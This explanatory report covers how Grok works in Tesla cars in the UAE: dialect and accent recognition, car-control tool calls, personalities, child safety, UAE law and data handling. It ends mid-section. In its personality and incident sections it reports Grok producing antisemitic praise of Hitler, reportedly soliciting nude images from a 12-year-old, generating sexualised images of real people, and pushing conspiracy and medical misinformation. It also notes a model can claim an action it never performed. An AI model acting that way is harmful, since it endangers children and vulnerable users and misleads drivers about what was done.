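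Speech recognition models make far more errors on Gulf Arabic than on Modern Standard Arabic. *Arab Voices* (2026) compares 14 models on both. The lowest word error rates were 10.2% for Modern Standard Arabic and 53.7% for Gulf Arabic, achieved by different models. The model that did best on Modern Standard Arabic had an error rate of 68.4% on Gulf Arabic. The worst Gulf result was 213.9%, or more than two errors for every word spoken.

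More recent results are somewhat better. *Almieyar* (2026) tests 12 systems on recordings of Arabic dialect speakers describing pictures chosen for their cultural content. Describing pictures produces more natural speech than reading aloud. On the four hours of Gulf speech, the two best results were 35.7% for Voxtral and 36.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe. Results for individual dialects within the Gulf group differed by up to 12.8 points, so performance on Emirati speech may be better or worse than the Gulf average.

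*Ramsa* (2026), a collection of Emirati Arabic recordings, tested existing systems without further training. They did best on interviews and documentaries. The hardest programme had rapid, overlapping conversation, and error rates reached about 73% to 79%. A family talking over one another in a car sounds more like that programme than like a documentary. *Ramsa* also cites a 2025 test called Alsanaa, in which an existing model had a 47% error rate on Emirati speech. It compares these results with a 2025 system that reached about 28% on Saudi Arabic after training aimed at the task. The Saudi figure suggests that much of the difficulty comes from a lack of suitable training and can be reduced.

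Mansoor and colleagues ran their tests in October and early November 2026, just after the UAE release. On 20 clips of Emirati Arabic, the eleven systems had word error rates between 48.8% and 61.8% at their default settings. Fourteen of the clips had error rates above 30% with every system. The sample is too small to rank the systems, but it shows that all of them performed poorly. The researchers also tried the regional dialect codes that some providers offer, which made almost no difference. The UAE entry in xAI's language list therefore doesn't guarantee that its system recognises Emirati Arabic well.

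There appears to be no independent score for Grok on Emirati Arabic. The closest substitute is xAI's own test, in which Grok Voice 2.0 transcribed thousands of short phrases in 24 languages. xAI reports that it was 1.5 to 2 times as accurate as Deepgram Nova 3 and ElevenLabs Scribe v2. Mansoor and colleagues tested Deepgram's model and the live version of ElevenLabs' on Emirati speech. If Grok had the same advantage there, its error rate would be between 24% and 41%. This is a rough estimate, because xAI's figure is an average over languages and short phrases are easier to compare than natural conversation. Even at 24%, Grok would get about two words wrong in an eight-word question.

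Arabic speakers who have trouble can try phrasing the question closer to Modern Standard Arabic, where the best systems make about one error in ten words. Many would find it odd to speak so formally to their car, but changing a word or two may be enough for a short question about a museum.

### English with many accents

Most people in the UAE are foreign residents, and English is often their common language. An assistant in Dubai therefore has to understand English as people from Kerala, Manila, Cairo and Lagos speak it. Published tests cover this much less than they cover Arabic dialects.

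One member of the research team read all the English recordings by Mansoor and colleagues, deliberately switching between American, South Asian, British and Irish accents, often within a message. In a quiet room, the eleven systems had error rates of 6.9% to 13.6% at their default settings, far below the rates for Emirati Arabic. A foreign resident who asks in English is therefore more likely to be understood correctly than an Emirati who asks in dialect. But one person's range of accents can't represent millions of speakers, and the researchers did not report results for each accent separately.

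There is little evidence on how well Grok itself understands different accents. The τ-voice Bench includes accented speech, but its single score also reflects noise, interruptions and task difficulty. Grok could have scored its 56.5% by doing well with Indian English and poorly with Filipino English, or the reverse. According to The Tech Outlook, Grok's maker described its spring 2026 model as tested on heavy accents but gave no figures for individual accents.

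Residents can also try their own language, though how well this works may depend on the language. Urdu is not on the speech-to-speech list, and Mansoor and colleagues found that several systems wrote Urdu speech in the script used for Hindi, which makes on-screen text useless to many Pakistani readers. This may matter less in a car, because spoken Urdu and Hindi are similar and the driver only needs to understand the answer. Malayalam speakers have no similarly close language to fall back on and would probably do better in English.

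## What Grok can operate in the car, and how reliably

Some requests to Grok require the car to do something. A driver leaving Dubai for Abu Dhabi might say, "Add a charging stop on the way, cool the cabin to 21 degrees and call Mariam." This involves the navigation system, the air conditioning and the driver's phone, none of which the language model controls directly.

### From one sentence to four instructions

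The model reaches these systems through tool calls. Before the conversation starts, developers give it a list of the tools it may use. Each entry has a name, a short description and the details the tool needs, such as a temperature in degrees. The model generates a tool call one token at a time, just as it generates words, but in a fixed format that other software can read. Tesla has not published its format or its list of tools. With invented names, the calls for this request might look like this:

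```
find_chargers(along="current route")
add_stop(place="charger 2")
set_temperature(celsius=21, zone="all")
call_contact(name="Mariam")
```

The request has three parts but needs four calls, because Grok has to find a charger before it can add one. The search returns a list, the model picks an entry, and the next call includes that entry's label. xAI describes a similar sequence for a parent who wants to stop at a grocery store on the way home and then take the children to swimming practice. Grok finds both addresses and adds the stops to the route.

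Before acting on a call, the car's software should check that the tool exists, the values make sense, and the car is in a state that allows the action. A call to set the cabin to 210 degrees, for example, has the right form but an impossible value. With Tesla's older voice commands, the car must be in Park before a driver can turn on Sentry Mode (its security cameras) or Pet Mode (climate control for an animal left inside), according to *Voice Commands*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual for Israel. Grok's calls probably go through the same checks, but Tesla has not confirmed this.

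The charging stop can go wrong in the most ways. Grok may mishear a place name, or choose a charger that is on the wrong side of the motorway or that the driver has already passed. The software can check that the charger is on the map, but not that it's the one the driver meant. A full battery easily covers the roughly 140 kilometres between the two cities, so a driver who asks for a stop may well be low on charge, and a bad choice would then matter.

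Setting the temperature is simpler because it needs only one number. The most likely mistake is changing the temperature on the driver's side but not the passenger's.

The phone call needs a phone connected over Bluetooth and a contact that matches the spoken name. Matching can fail if the driver has two contacts named Mariam, or saved her name in Arabic script but speaks English to the car. A wrong call is the hardest of these mistakes to undo, because the other phone has already rung. It makes sense to place the call last, since it takes over the microphones and speakers.

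After each action, the software sends the result back to the model, which generates a spoken confirmation. The route on the screen is better evidence than this confirmation that a stop was added. Grok's voice models can start talking while a tool is still running, so the driver may hear about a new stop before the navigation system has accepted it. A language model can also generate "I've added a charging stop" without having called a tool, because the sentence is a plausible reply.

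### What each update added

Tesla connected Grok to the car in stages:

| Update | Software version | What Grok gained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2025.26 | Conversation only |
| December 2025 | 2025.44.25.1 | Setting and editing a route |
| Spring 2026 | 2026.14 | "Hey Grok" and reminders tied to a place |
| Summer 2026 | 2026.26 | Phone calls, music, climate, glovebox, a search of the Controls menu, and questions about the car |

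McDee (2025) reported that in the first version, a driver who asked Grok to turn up the heat got information about the temperature, but the cabin did not get warmer.

Grok gained control of navigation in Tesla's holiday update that December. Drivers could add several stops and remove or reorder them during the trip without touching the screen, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025). One of Tesla's examples, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6* (2026), is finding a Supercharger within walking distance of a coffee shop. That request combines two searches and a judgement about distance, which older voice control would struggle with.

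The spring update let Grok give drivers reminders when they reach a certain place. iPhone in Canada's *Tesla 2026 Spring Update* (2026) gives the example of picking up dinner, and IT之家's *特斯拉车载AI助手Grok将登陆全欧洲，并进入更多亚洲国家* (2026) mentions reminders on arriving at home or work.

The summer update gave Grok most of its control over the car. iPhone in Canada's *Tesla 2026 Summer Update Revealed, FSD 14 Lite Hits Canada* (2026) lists calls, music, climate, the glovebox and questions about the car. The release notes collected in Teslascope's *Update Rollout* add searching the Controls menu, which holds most of the car's settings. According to TechRadar's *Ny Tesla-opdatering gør endelig Grok til den hjælpsomme assistent*, Grok can also answer calls, skip tracks and change the radio station.

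IT之家 expected the climate commands to include seat heating or ventilation. xAI has since mentioned seat heaters but not seat ventilation, which a driver in Dubai would use far more often.

In September, the Israeli site Srugim reported that Grok could make calls through a connected phone but could not yet send texts. Tesla's manual for Israel lists "Text" followed by a contact's name among the older voice commands, so a driver may still need both systems. Pressing the microphone button starts the older system, and holding it down starts Grok.

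### Which functions reached the UAE

UAE owners very probably got all the functions in the table at once. Their release came with version 2026.32.7, which is newer than the summer update. IT之家 also reported that Tesla would bring the summer functions to every market with Grok at the same time. But nobody in the UAE seems to have published a list of the commands that work.

A car's software version alone doesn't show whether Grok is available in it. Tesla-Info's *Tesla Software Release 2026.14.2* (2026) recorded the spring software, with "Hey Grok" among its features, on cars in the UAE by mid-May, but Grok arrived four months later. Grok Bot can order coffee or manage a calendar, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026), but UAE owners were still waiting for it in late September.

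Tesla's documents have not reliably described what Grok can do. In April 2026, Tesla still said on its US support page that Grok did not issue commands to the car, although Grok had been able to change the route since December. Tesla later corrected at least some of its documentation, which now includes vehicle commands, according to Autocar Philippines' *Tesla Grok AI gets new update, can now control more car funtions*. Tesla has a UAE edition of its *Cybertruck Owner's Manual* for software version 2026.14, which predates Grok's arrival in the country.

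xAI suggests asking Grok itself for the full list. This is convenient, but Grok's answers about its own functions can be wrong, as Canadian owners found when it told them that it had not been released in their country. Trying a command while parked is more reliable.

### The test of 170 commands

The best available figure for reliability is 68%, from a test by Drive Tesla Canada, a site for Tesla owners. Its testers gave Grok 170 different spoken commands on version 2026.26.6.5, part of the summer update, and Grok carried out 116 without the driver's help, according to Sama News, a Palestinian news site that reported the results in Arabic. Grok folded the mirrors, ran the wipers at full speed, changed the cabin temperature, and opened the glovebox and the self-driving app.

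Some of these commands go beyond what Tesla has announced for Grok. The summer release notes mention neither mirrors nor wipers, but both are on Tesla's list of older voice commands. Grok may pass these requests to the older system or reach the settings through its search of the Controls menu.

Sama News does not break down the 54 failures by cause. Some commands may have been for functions that Tesla has not connected to Grok. Others may have failed because Grok misunderstood them or because the car did not allow the action at that moment.

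Grok's success rate on supported functions depends on how many of the 54 failed commands asked for unsupported ones. If none did, the rate was 68%. If 34 did, Grok carried out 116 of the other 136 commands, or 85%. If all 54 did, the rate was 100%. The test is consistent with any figure from 68% to 100%.

If Grok can't send texts, rewording the request won't help, but if it misheard the driver, a second attempt may work. An owner can tell which problem it is by parking the car and making the same request in several ways. If every version fails but the older voice commands can do it, Tesla has probably not connected that function to Grok.

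The 68% also may not hold in ordinary use, because the testers chose the commands and most drivers don't ask for 170 different things. Someone who mainly wants directions and a cooler cabin will probably have more success than someone who works through every menu.

A request with several parts is less likely to succeed completely than a single command. If each part of the Dubai driver's request had an independent 68% chance of success, all three would succeed only about 31% of the time (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68). At 95% each, the figure would be about 86%. The real figure is probably closer to 86%, because Tesla has announced all three functions. If the driver needs the charging stop, it is still safer to ask for it separately.

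No one appears to have published a test of Grok in a Tesla in the UAE, in any language. Grok may do worse with Emirati Arabic than it did in the Canadian test. At an error rate of 24%, the lower end of the rough estimate for Grok, it would recognize every word of a four-word command only about a third of the time if the errors were independent. Many errors would be harmless because Grok can often work out a command from the remaining words, but a wrong name or number would not be.

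### What reviewers found

The most detailed review comes from the United Kingdom. Wiltshire (2026), in *Tesla's Grok is the best AI assistant I've ever used*, tried Grok for the car-buying site Carwow in March, before the summer update. He asked for a route to Newcastle that would get him there with 80% charge left and include a charging stop near a decent place for lunch. Grok entered the route and its stops within a few seconds. The car also prepares its battery for fast charging as it approaches such a stop.

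He was even more impressed by how Grok handled a road closure missing from the map. He could tell it which stretch of the A421 was closed and ask for the quickest way home around it. A driver in Sharjah who hears about a flooded underpass could make the same kind of request. A fixed list of commands rarely covers such requests, because the driver gives a fact about the road as well as a destination.

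Grok could also report the battery level and tyre pressures. It could not yet control the climate or the heated seats, but Wiltshire found that Tesla's standard voice commands did this quite well.

He called the Assistant personality groundbreaking but thought most of the others ranged from flawed to unpleasant. He also found that Grok loses access to the rest of the car when any personality other than Assistant is on, so a UAE owner whose navigation requests suddenly stop working can check which one is selected.

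Wiltshire described requests that worked, but he did not count how many he tried, so his praise and the 68% figure from Canada can both be right. He also tested Grok in English, on British roads.

Other writers mostly agree that Grok lacked control of the car before the summer. Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work* found Grok most useful for navigation and hands-free information, and described its separation from the car's controls as a deliberate limit. Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* called control of the car "the piece Grok was missing". Poultney (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Summer Update makes Grok the smart assistant* that the update fixed one of his biggest problems with Grok in the car. Electrek and Poultney were writing as the update came out, so their articles are better evidence of what Tesla added than of how well it works.

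### Where Grok stops and the driving system starts

Grok can change the destination in the car's navigation, but it can't steer, accelerate or brake. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) follows the navigation route, so if it is on and the driver asks Grok for a different destination, the car drives there, as Tesla North explains.

A misheard name can therefore change where the car goes. Suppose the system is driving towards Abu Dhabi and Grok wrongly changes the destination to Al Ain. The car would follow the new route and could leave the motorway at the next suitable exit. The driving system would still handle the lanes and traffic, but it could not detect the mistaken destination. The driver would have to notice the new route and correct it or take over.

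Tesla's older voice commands also exclude driving functions, such as shifting between drive modes, but cover most other touchscreen functions, according to Tesla's support page *Voice Commands*. In the Canadian test, Grok opened the self-driving app, which is different from starting the self-driving system.

Most UAE owners may not face this situation yet, because Tesla limits Full Self-Driving to countries that have approved it. Abu Dhabi's transport authority has announced supervised road trials to check that the technology is ready before any wider use, according to Zawya's *The Integrated Transport Centre oversees Tesla’s first advanced autonomous road trials*. The UAE does not appear to have given general approval since. Without Full Self-Driving, a wrong destination changes only the directions the driver sees and hears.

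Musk wants Grok to do more, and said in June 2026 that drivers would be able to speak to the car as they would to a chauffeur. TechDefused's *Elon Musk is adding a voice interface to Full Self-Driving* gives the examples of "turn right here" and a request to drop passengers at an entrance before parking far away. IT之家 also lists pulling over and changing lanes. Musk expected the feature in about three months, which would have been September.

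Spoken driving commands had apparently still not arrived by early December. Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving in the United States on 21 November. Its announcement, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), covers better handling of dangerous situations, slowing for speed cameras and a live view of what the system plans to do, but does not mention them. The driver must still watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

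Musk has since promised that drivers will be able to touch a spot on the live view and have the car go there, for short, precise manoeuvres. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) reports that he expected this within one to two weeks of late November.

Spoken driving commands are harder to handle than spoken destinations, partly because of delay. Grok Voice 2.0 takes about 0.7 seconds to produce the first sound of a reply. A car at 120 km/h covers about 23 metres in that time, in addition to the distance it travels while the driver is speaking. By the time the system has processed "turn right here", the car may have passed the turning. A workable version would probably treat the command as a request and let the driving system carry it out at the next safe place.

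### Assistants in rival cars

Tesla was late to connect a language model to the car's controls. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, which all sell cars in the UAE, have launched assistants that handle both general questions and requests about the car, according to TechRadar. Several Chinese makers have long let drivers operate important functions, including the windows, by voice. Electrek writes that such assistants are now standard in China even in cheaper cars, and describes the summer update as Tesla catching up.

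Wiltshire describes Volkswagen's ChatGPT as a layer behind the normal voice assistant. It can tell a story or suggest a recipe, but it isn't connected to the car's systems in the way Grok is. He preferred Grok for this reason, even before it could change the temperature. An assistant that runs requests through an older command system first may still be more predictable for simple ones.

Tesla's announcements for Grok don't mention windows. Tesla's manual for Israel describes a different voice assistant, available only in some cars, that lets passengers close windows and turn on the heating in the second row. Passengers start it by saying "Hey Tesla" or the Chinese equivalent. It has no access to safety and security features.

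These comparisons come from Europe, North America and China, and carmakers may offer different functions or languages in the Gulf. No published test seems to compare the assistants in cars sold in the UAE. A buyer in Dubai choosing between a Tesla and a BMW can learn more by spending ten minutes in each parked car, making everyday requests in the language they normally speak.

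## Personalities, unsuitable answers and children

Grok can operate the car only in its Assistant personality. The others are for conversation and range from children's stories to, in some countries, sexual role-play.

### How a personality works

All the personalities probably run on the same language model, but for each one the software places different written instructions, usually called a system prompt, before the conversation. Tesla has not published its instructions, but those for Storyteller might read: "Tell short, original stories for a car journey. Let the listener choose what happens next. Keep the language clean." The model generates a reply that fits both the instructions and the driver's words. If the instructions are to disagree with everything, the model will argue with a driver's remark about the heat in Dubai.

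eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes the personalities in Grok's phone apps as a way to adjust its tone and style. They also change what Grok is willing to talk about, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), for which an American non-profit organisation tested the chatbot with teenagers' accounts.

The voice is a separate choice. The Independent describes Ara as upbeat, Eve as soothing, Rex as calm, Sal as smooth and Leo as a British man. The only British accent Wiltshire found in his test car was a woman's, and he also found a comedy voice that imitates someone stoned. The selection may therefore vary between cars or software versions. A calm voice may make a wrong answer more convincing, even though the choice of voice in principle changes only the sound.

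### Why instructions can fail

Instructions, like any other text the model receives, make some words more likely and others less likely, but they rule nothing out. If good instructions cut the share of unsuitable replies from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a million replies would still include about a hundred unsuitable ones.

A personality's instructions can also fail to account for driving. When Wiltshire tried Meditation, it began by inviting him to close his eyes, and Motivation told him to do 20 press-ups. Both suggestions are useless or dangerous at the wheel. Language Tutor asked him to repeat a German phrase, but when he did, Grok carried on in German and the lesson ended. The model's tendency to reply in the user's language had probably overridden its instructions to teach.

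The model also follows its instructions less reliably in long conversations, because the instructions become a small part of the text it has to take into account. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations, Good Rudi, a red panda character that the phone app offers to users under 18, began to reply with the voices and sexual content of the adult characters, possibly for this reason.

Developers therefore add other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or running a second program that checks its replies. Wiltshire saw signs of such safeguards in Sexy mode, when Grok moved towards a dark subject unprompted but stopped fairly quickly.

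### Which personalities UAE owners get

Reports on the UAE release list nine personalities. The Independent lists the same nine for the United Kingdom, plus five for adults, and the Australian site WhichCar gives the same fourteen for Australia:

| Personalities | UAE | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, Language Tutor, Storyteller, Meditation | yes | yes | yes |
| Therapist, Doc, Conspiracy | yes | yes | yes |
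| Kids Story Time, Kids Trivia Game | yes | yes | yes |
| Unhinged, Sexy, Romantic, Argumentative, Motivation (all 18+) | not reported | yes | yes |

The full set of fourteen personalities existed before Tesla released Grok in its cars in any country. Not a Tesla App's *Tesla Update 2025.20 Tear Down Reveals Grok Personalities and Icons* listed them after a hacker looked through Tesla's software.

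The five personalities missing from the UAE reports are the five that Tesla restricts to adults elsewhere. They include Motivation, which a journalist would have had little reason to leave out. The UAE list therefore probably follows Tesla's grouping, and Tesla may have announced the release without the adult group. The adult personalities could still be in the cars.

No Tesla page for the UAE seems to list Grok's personalities. On its American support page, Tesla says only that they range from Storyteller to Unhinged, and it has given no reason for a difference between countries. The voice commands chapter of Tesla's UAE owner's manual did not mention Grok in August 2026, a month before the release. Owners can check which personalities are available by parking and opening the list in the Grok app.

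The adult personalities are crude in the countries that have them. Wiltshire found that Unhinged swore heavily almost at once, and that Sexy described sexual acts without encouragement. InsideEVs' *‘Ain’t No Way It Said That’* describes clips from 2025 in which Grok goes from polite to profane within seconds and uses racial slurs, but it also raises the possibility that the clips were staged. Tesla has not explained how it moderates these modes while someone is driving, according to WhichCar.

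### Therapist, Doc and Conspiracy

Someone who selects the Therapist personality may expect it to notice when they are in danger and direct them to help, as a counsellor would. Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that it often did neither. It responded suitably only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. When testers were reluctant to talk to an adult about their problems, Grok supported their reluctance, and when they described symptoms of psychosis, it added conspiratorial ideas.

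Those tests covered the phone app, the website and X, not cars, and the findings are about the chatbot in general rather than the Therapist personality. Instructions to act as a therapist might improve the answers, or might just make the same answers sound more professional.

It is unclear whether Doc is meant seriously. WhichCar groups it with Conspiracy as a novelty, while Auto Express describes it as designed for medical questions. An owner who takes it seriously could be misled. When a tester with a 14-year-old's account mentioned getting bored and annoyed quickly, Grok brought up ADHD, mania and anxiety, according to Common Sense Media. It also repeated false claims about vaccines. Wiltshire advises drivers to ignore both Therapist and Doc.

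The Conspiracy personality told Wiltshire that electric cars were a plot by the global elite to stop people from moving around. Its name makes clear what kind of answers it gives, but a child in the back seat may not know which personality is on, and hears the same confident voice. In Common Sense Media's tests, Grok treated the claim that the moon landing was faked as a hidden truth and implied that the user could trust only Grok. Such answers could seriously harm a listener who already suffers from paranoia.

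Grok comes with few warnings. Tesla's American page has no medical disclaimer, and it is unclear whether the car shows one when a driver selects Therapist or Doc. xAI's terms of service warn that, depending on how a person uses Grok, it may produce coarse language, sexual situations and violence. Someone who uses guest mode, which needs no account, may not have read those terms.

### Failures since July 2025

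Grok's best-known failure came in early July 2025, just before it first appeared in cars. In replies to users on X, it praised Adolf Hitler, singled out a person with an apparently Jewish surname and called itself MechaHitler. The service went offline for a time, according to TechRadar's *Tesla introduces Grok AI into some of its cars*. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code, which had made Grok susceptible to existing user posts, including extremist ones. George reported that the company removed that code.

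If xAI's explanation is right, other people's posts were part of the model's input and influenced its replies more than its instructions did. Removing one piece of code fixed that fault, but outside text can still influence Grok's answers. In a car, Grok has no public thread to reply to, though it does search X.

The most serious case in a Tesla comes from Toronto, in the month Canadian cars got Grok. MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) summarises a CBC News report in which Farah Nasser, a former broadcaster, said that during a conversation about football, Grok had asked her 12-year-old son to send nude pictures. The setting for adult content was off, but so was the children's mode. xAI sent CBC an automated reply, and Tesla did not respond.

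The boy had chosen an option called Gork, which the car described only as a "lazy male". AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids* reported his mother's objection that this gave no hint of adult content. Sources differ on whether Gork is a voice or a personality. If it has its own instructions, a child who selects it to change the voice also changes what Grok may say.

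The evidence for the request is Nasser's account. She was driving and did not record it, though she later filmed herself asking Grok about it. Daily Hive quotes Grok first denying it had said this and then joking that it might have been a typo. These replies neither confirm nor refute her account, because Grok keeps no memory from one session to the next. The OECD's *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto* (2025) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, partly AI-generated, and is not separate confirmation. Still, her account is detailed, and Common Sense Media also found sexual replies to minors in its tests a few weeks later.

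Neither company seems to have announced a change to Grok in cars as a result. The Independent's list of British voices in February 2026 doesn't include Gork, but the stoned comedy voice that Wiltshire heard a month later sounds rather like it.

The third failure began in late December 2025, when large numbers of people on X started using Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs of real people, mostly women and girls. The non-profit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. Fortune (2026) reported that about 2% showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger. xAI replied to the magazine with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies", while X did not deny that the images existed.

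Several governments opened investigations, and some banned the service. California's attorney general started an investigation on 14 January. Canada's response was more muted, and most of its officials stayed on X, according to Carleton University's *Why Canada’s Reaction to the Grok Scandal Is So Muted*.

xAI's first measure, by 9 January, was to limit image generation to paying subscribers. On 15 January it restricted the editing of pictures of real people. Common Sense Media still found it fairly easy to produce revealing fakes after that. Wiltshire wrote in March that users on X could no longer do this, but he was reviewing a car and does not describe testing it. Protect Young Eyes, an organisation that advises parents, also reports that people were still finding ways around the restrictions.

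This failure can't happen in the same form in a Tesla, because Grok in the car does not generate images or video. It matters to owners mainly as evidence of how the company handles complaints. In July 2025 the company apologised and explained itself within days, but in the two later cases journalists got an automated message.

### Children in the car

Kids Story Time offers made-up stories and Kids Trivia Game is a quiz. Wiltshire thought they worked reasonably well and might keep very young children occupied until the end of a journey. Grok can access the car only in the Assistant personality, so a child playing the trivia game can't change the route by accident.

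xAI's own terms sit oddly with these personalities. They set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17, which rules out most of the children who would enjoy Kids Story Time.

The phone app asks for the user's age at sign-up but does not check the answer. Someone who gives an age under 18 gets the default chat, the two children's voice modes and Good Rudi. Parents can also switch on Kids Mode and lock it with a PIN, but Protect Young Eyes points out that the lock fails if the child knows the PIN or can reset the app.

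Kids Mode also let unsuitable material through. With it switched on and the age set to 14, Grok made a cruel joke about obese people and used language that played down sexual assault. Common Sense Media (2026) released the results on 27 January, and Robbie Torney, its head of AI assessments, said, "Kids Mode doesn't work." The tests show that Grok gives such replies but not how often, and the examples come mostly from text chats and Good Rudi. Kids Story Time in a car may produce fewer of them, because a story gives a child fewer chances to steer Grok towards an unsuitable subject.

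Much less is known about parental controls in the car. The Toronto reports mention a children's mode and a separate setting for adult content, but it is unclear whether the children's mode is more than the two children's personalities. Tesla's American page describes no PIN or other lock. Guest mode has no account and therefore no stated age, so Grok may be unable to tell that a user is a child unless the child mentions it.

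The most useful precaution is to select the personality while parked and check what the last driver left on. In the Toronto case, the adult setting was off, and Nasser knew what had happened because she was listening. If a child had been using the phone app with headphones, no adult would have heard the exchange.

### What UAE law might require

Federal Decree-Law No. 26 of 2025 on Child Digital Safety could apply to much of this. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies have until January 2027 to comply, according to Clyde & Co's *UAE issues landmark Child Digital Safety Law* (2026). Tesla introduced Grok in the UAE during this grace period, a little over three months before it ends.

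The Dubai lawyer El Hachem (2026) explains in *UAE Federal Decree Law No. 26 Of 2025 On Child Digital Safety* that the law covers digital platforms that operate in the UAE or target users there, including those of foreign companies. Husain, in *UAE Child Digital Safety Law explained*, lists search engines, "smart applications" and streaming services among those covered, but not chatbots or cars. Grok in a Tesla closely resembles a smart application and also searches the web, so the law probably covers it, though no UAE authority appears to have confirmed this. It is also unclear whether the duties would fall on Tesla, which puts Grok in the car, or on Grok's maker, which runs the model.

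As Husain describes it in *UAE Child Digital Safety Law*, the definition of harmful content covers online material that could damage children's morals, mental well-being or social values and that also breaks media standards. Some of what the Conspiracy personality produces might well meet the first condition. The second depends on the UAE's rules for media content, and it is unsettled how those apply to a spoken reply that a model generates once, for the people in one car.

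Platforms must check users' ages in a way that suits the risk, and provide tools such as content filters and age ratings. How strict these duties are depends on a risk classification of platforms, which the UAE Government still described as forthcoming on 23 June 2026. In January El Hachem was also waiting for a separate regulation on penalties, although the law already allows the authorities to block a service partly or completely. If the authorities classify Grok as high-risk, a guest mode without any age check would be hard to defend.

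UAE law also requires parents to monitor what their children do online, use parental controls and report harmful content, according to The Media Line's *UAE Law Makes Parents Legally Responsible for Children’s Online Safety*. A parent who is driving can easily hear what Grok says to a child, but can use parental controls only if the car has them.

The UAE has also set a minimum age of 15 for social media, in Cabinet Decision No. 106 of 2026. *UAE social media ban for under-15s to start in 12 months* (Al Nowais, 2026) reports that the ban will start around June 2027 and include tourists. The ban covers personal accounts, posting, commenting and public groups. A conversation with Grok in a car involves none of these, so the ban probably does not apply to it, even though Grok is also part of X.

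The child safety law also bars platforms from collecting or using personal data from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. This rule is relevant to family cars because when a child asks Grok a question, the car sends out a recording of the child's voice.

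## Where voice, location and contact data go

When a driver talks to Grok, the recording goes to Grok's maker, SpaceXSI. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, dated February 2026, states that Grok interactions "remain anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to you or your vehicle". Grok needs separate permission to use the car's precise location. Tesla says it does not send the contacts involved in phone calls to the AI provider.

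These promises cover Tesla's own conduct. Tesla leaves the conversations to SpaceXSI and its privacy policy. The most detailed account of what SpaceXSI keeps is a list of answers for consumers that xAI (2025) published two months before Grok appeared in any car. It covers the phone app and the website and does not mention cars. If the same rules apply in a Tesla, the data goes to these places:

| Data | What Tesla gets | What SpaceXSI gets | Storage period | What the driver can do |
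|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio of a request | Nothing it links to driver or car | The recording | Not published | Turn off "Hey Grok" and use the button |
| Text of the conversation | Nothing it links to driver or car | Requests and replies | With an account, until deletion plus up to 30 days; for guests, no stated limit | Delete it in the Grok app (account only) |
| Precise location | Nothing it links to the driver, except after events such as a crash | Coordinates, with permission | Not published | Leave the setting off |
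| Phone contacts | Nothing by default | Nothing, according to Tesla | No fixed period in the car | Refuse the car access to the phone's contacts |
| Grok account | Not published | Account details | Until deletion, plus up to 30 days | Use guest mode |

### Consumer terms or business terms

SpaceXSI has different terms for consumers and businesses, and it is unclear which apply to a conversation in a car. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded in *User content used for model training* (2026) that the consumer privacy policy is dated 11 October 2026 and excludes data the company processes for business customers, such as those using its developer interface.

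Tesla may be a business customer of SpaceXSI, because its cars were using the developer version of Grok's voice system in December 2025. The data terms that SpaceXSI (2026) issued for business customers on 22 September require them to send personal data only through a service with zero data retention, where SpaceXSI deletes the content immediately after processing it.

Tesla, however, refers drivers to the AI company's privacy notice, and a signed-in driver's history syncs across devices. Tesla is unlikely to be the company storing that history, because it promises anonymity, so signed-in conversations almost certainly come under the consumer terms. Guest conversations could come under either set of terms, so they could be deleted immediately or stored without a stated limit.

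### Sound, text and searches

Asking Grok to cool the cabin sends out more data than giving the same order through Tesla's older voice commands. With the older commands, Tesla processes a transcript but captures no audio, and it does not associate the transcript with the owner's account or the vehicle identification number. Grok requires audio to be sent to its server. Drivers can still use the older commands instead.

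According to xAI, a limited number of authorised SpaceXSI employees may review conversations to improve the models, investigate misuse or meet legal obligations. When a user deletes a conversation, the company may take up to 30 days to erase it, and ConductAtlas (2026) found the same period in the May 2026 terms. The company may keep a conversation longer for safety, security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the text from the user's account.

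Part of a question may also reach a third company, Brave Software. xAI (2025) wrote in its privacy addendum for Europe that it shares parts of users' input with Brave to get search results. A question about the Louvre Abu Dhabi could therefore reach Brave as a search query, unless SpaceXSI has since changed its search provider.

Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI's coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes in a test of a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as necessary. Musk promised to delete all the user data uploaded until then. Nothing suggests that Grok in cars has the same fault. An owner with some technical skill could measure how much the car uploads over home Wi-Fi, though encryption would probably hide the content.

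### Location without the location setting

Grok works without the car's precise location, though Tesla says sharing it makes results more accurate. SpaceXSI promises in its privacy policy to get consent before collecting precise location, according to a version ConductAtlas captured in July 2026.

SpaceXSI can still learn roughly where the car is when the setting is off. Every internet connection has an IP address, and a since-replaced xAI policy (xAI, 2024) described inferring a user's city from it. This guess may be wrong on a mobile network, because the address can belong to the operator's equipment in another city.

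The requests themselves can reveal more. A driver who asks for directions to a particular villa in Mirdif gives Grok the address. If Grok searches for chargers along the route, results in Al Quoz show the model where the car is, even without coordinates. Tesla has not said whether it limits such results when the driver has refused to share precise location.

Tesla's policy is not to link location to an owner's identity or keep a history of where the owner has been, except for safety events such as a collision or automatic emergency braking.

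### Can Grok call Mariam without seeing the address book?

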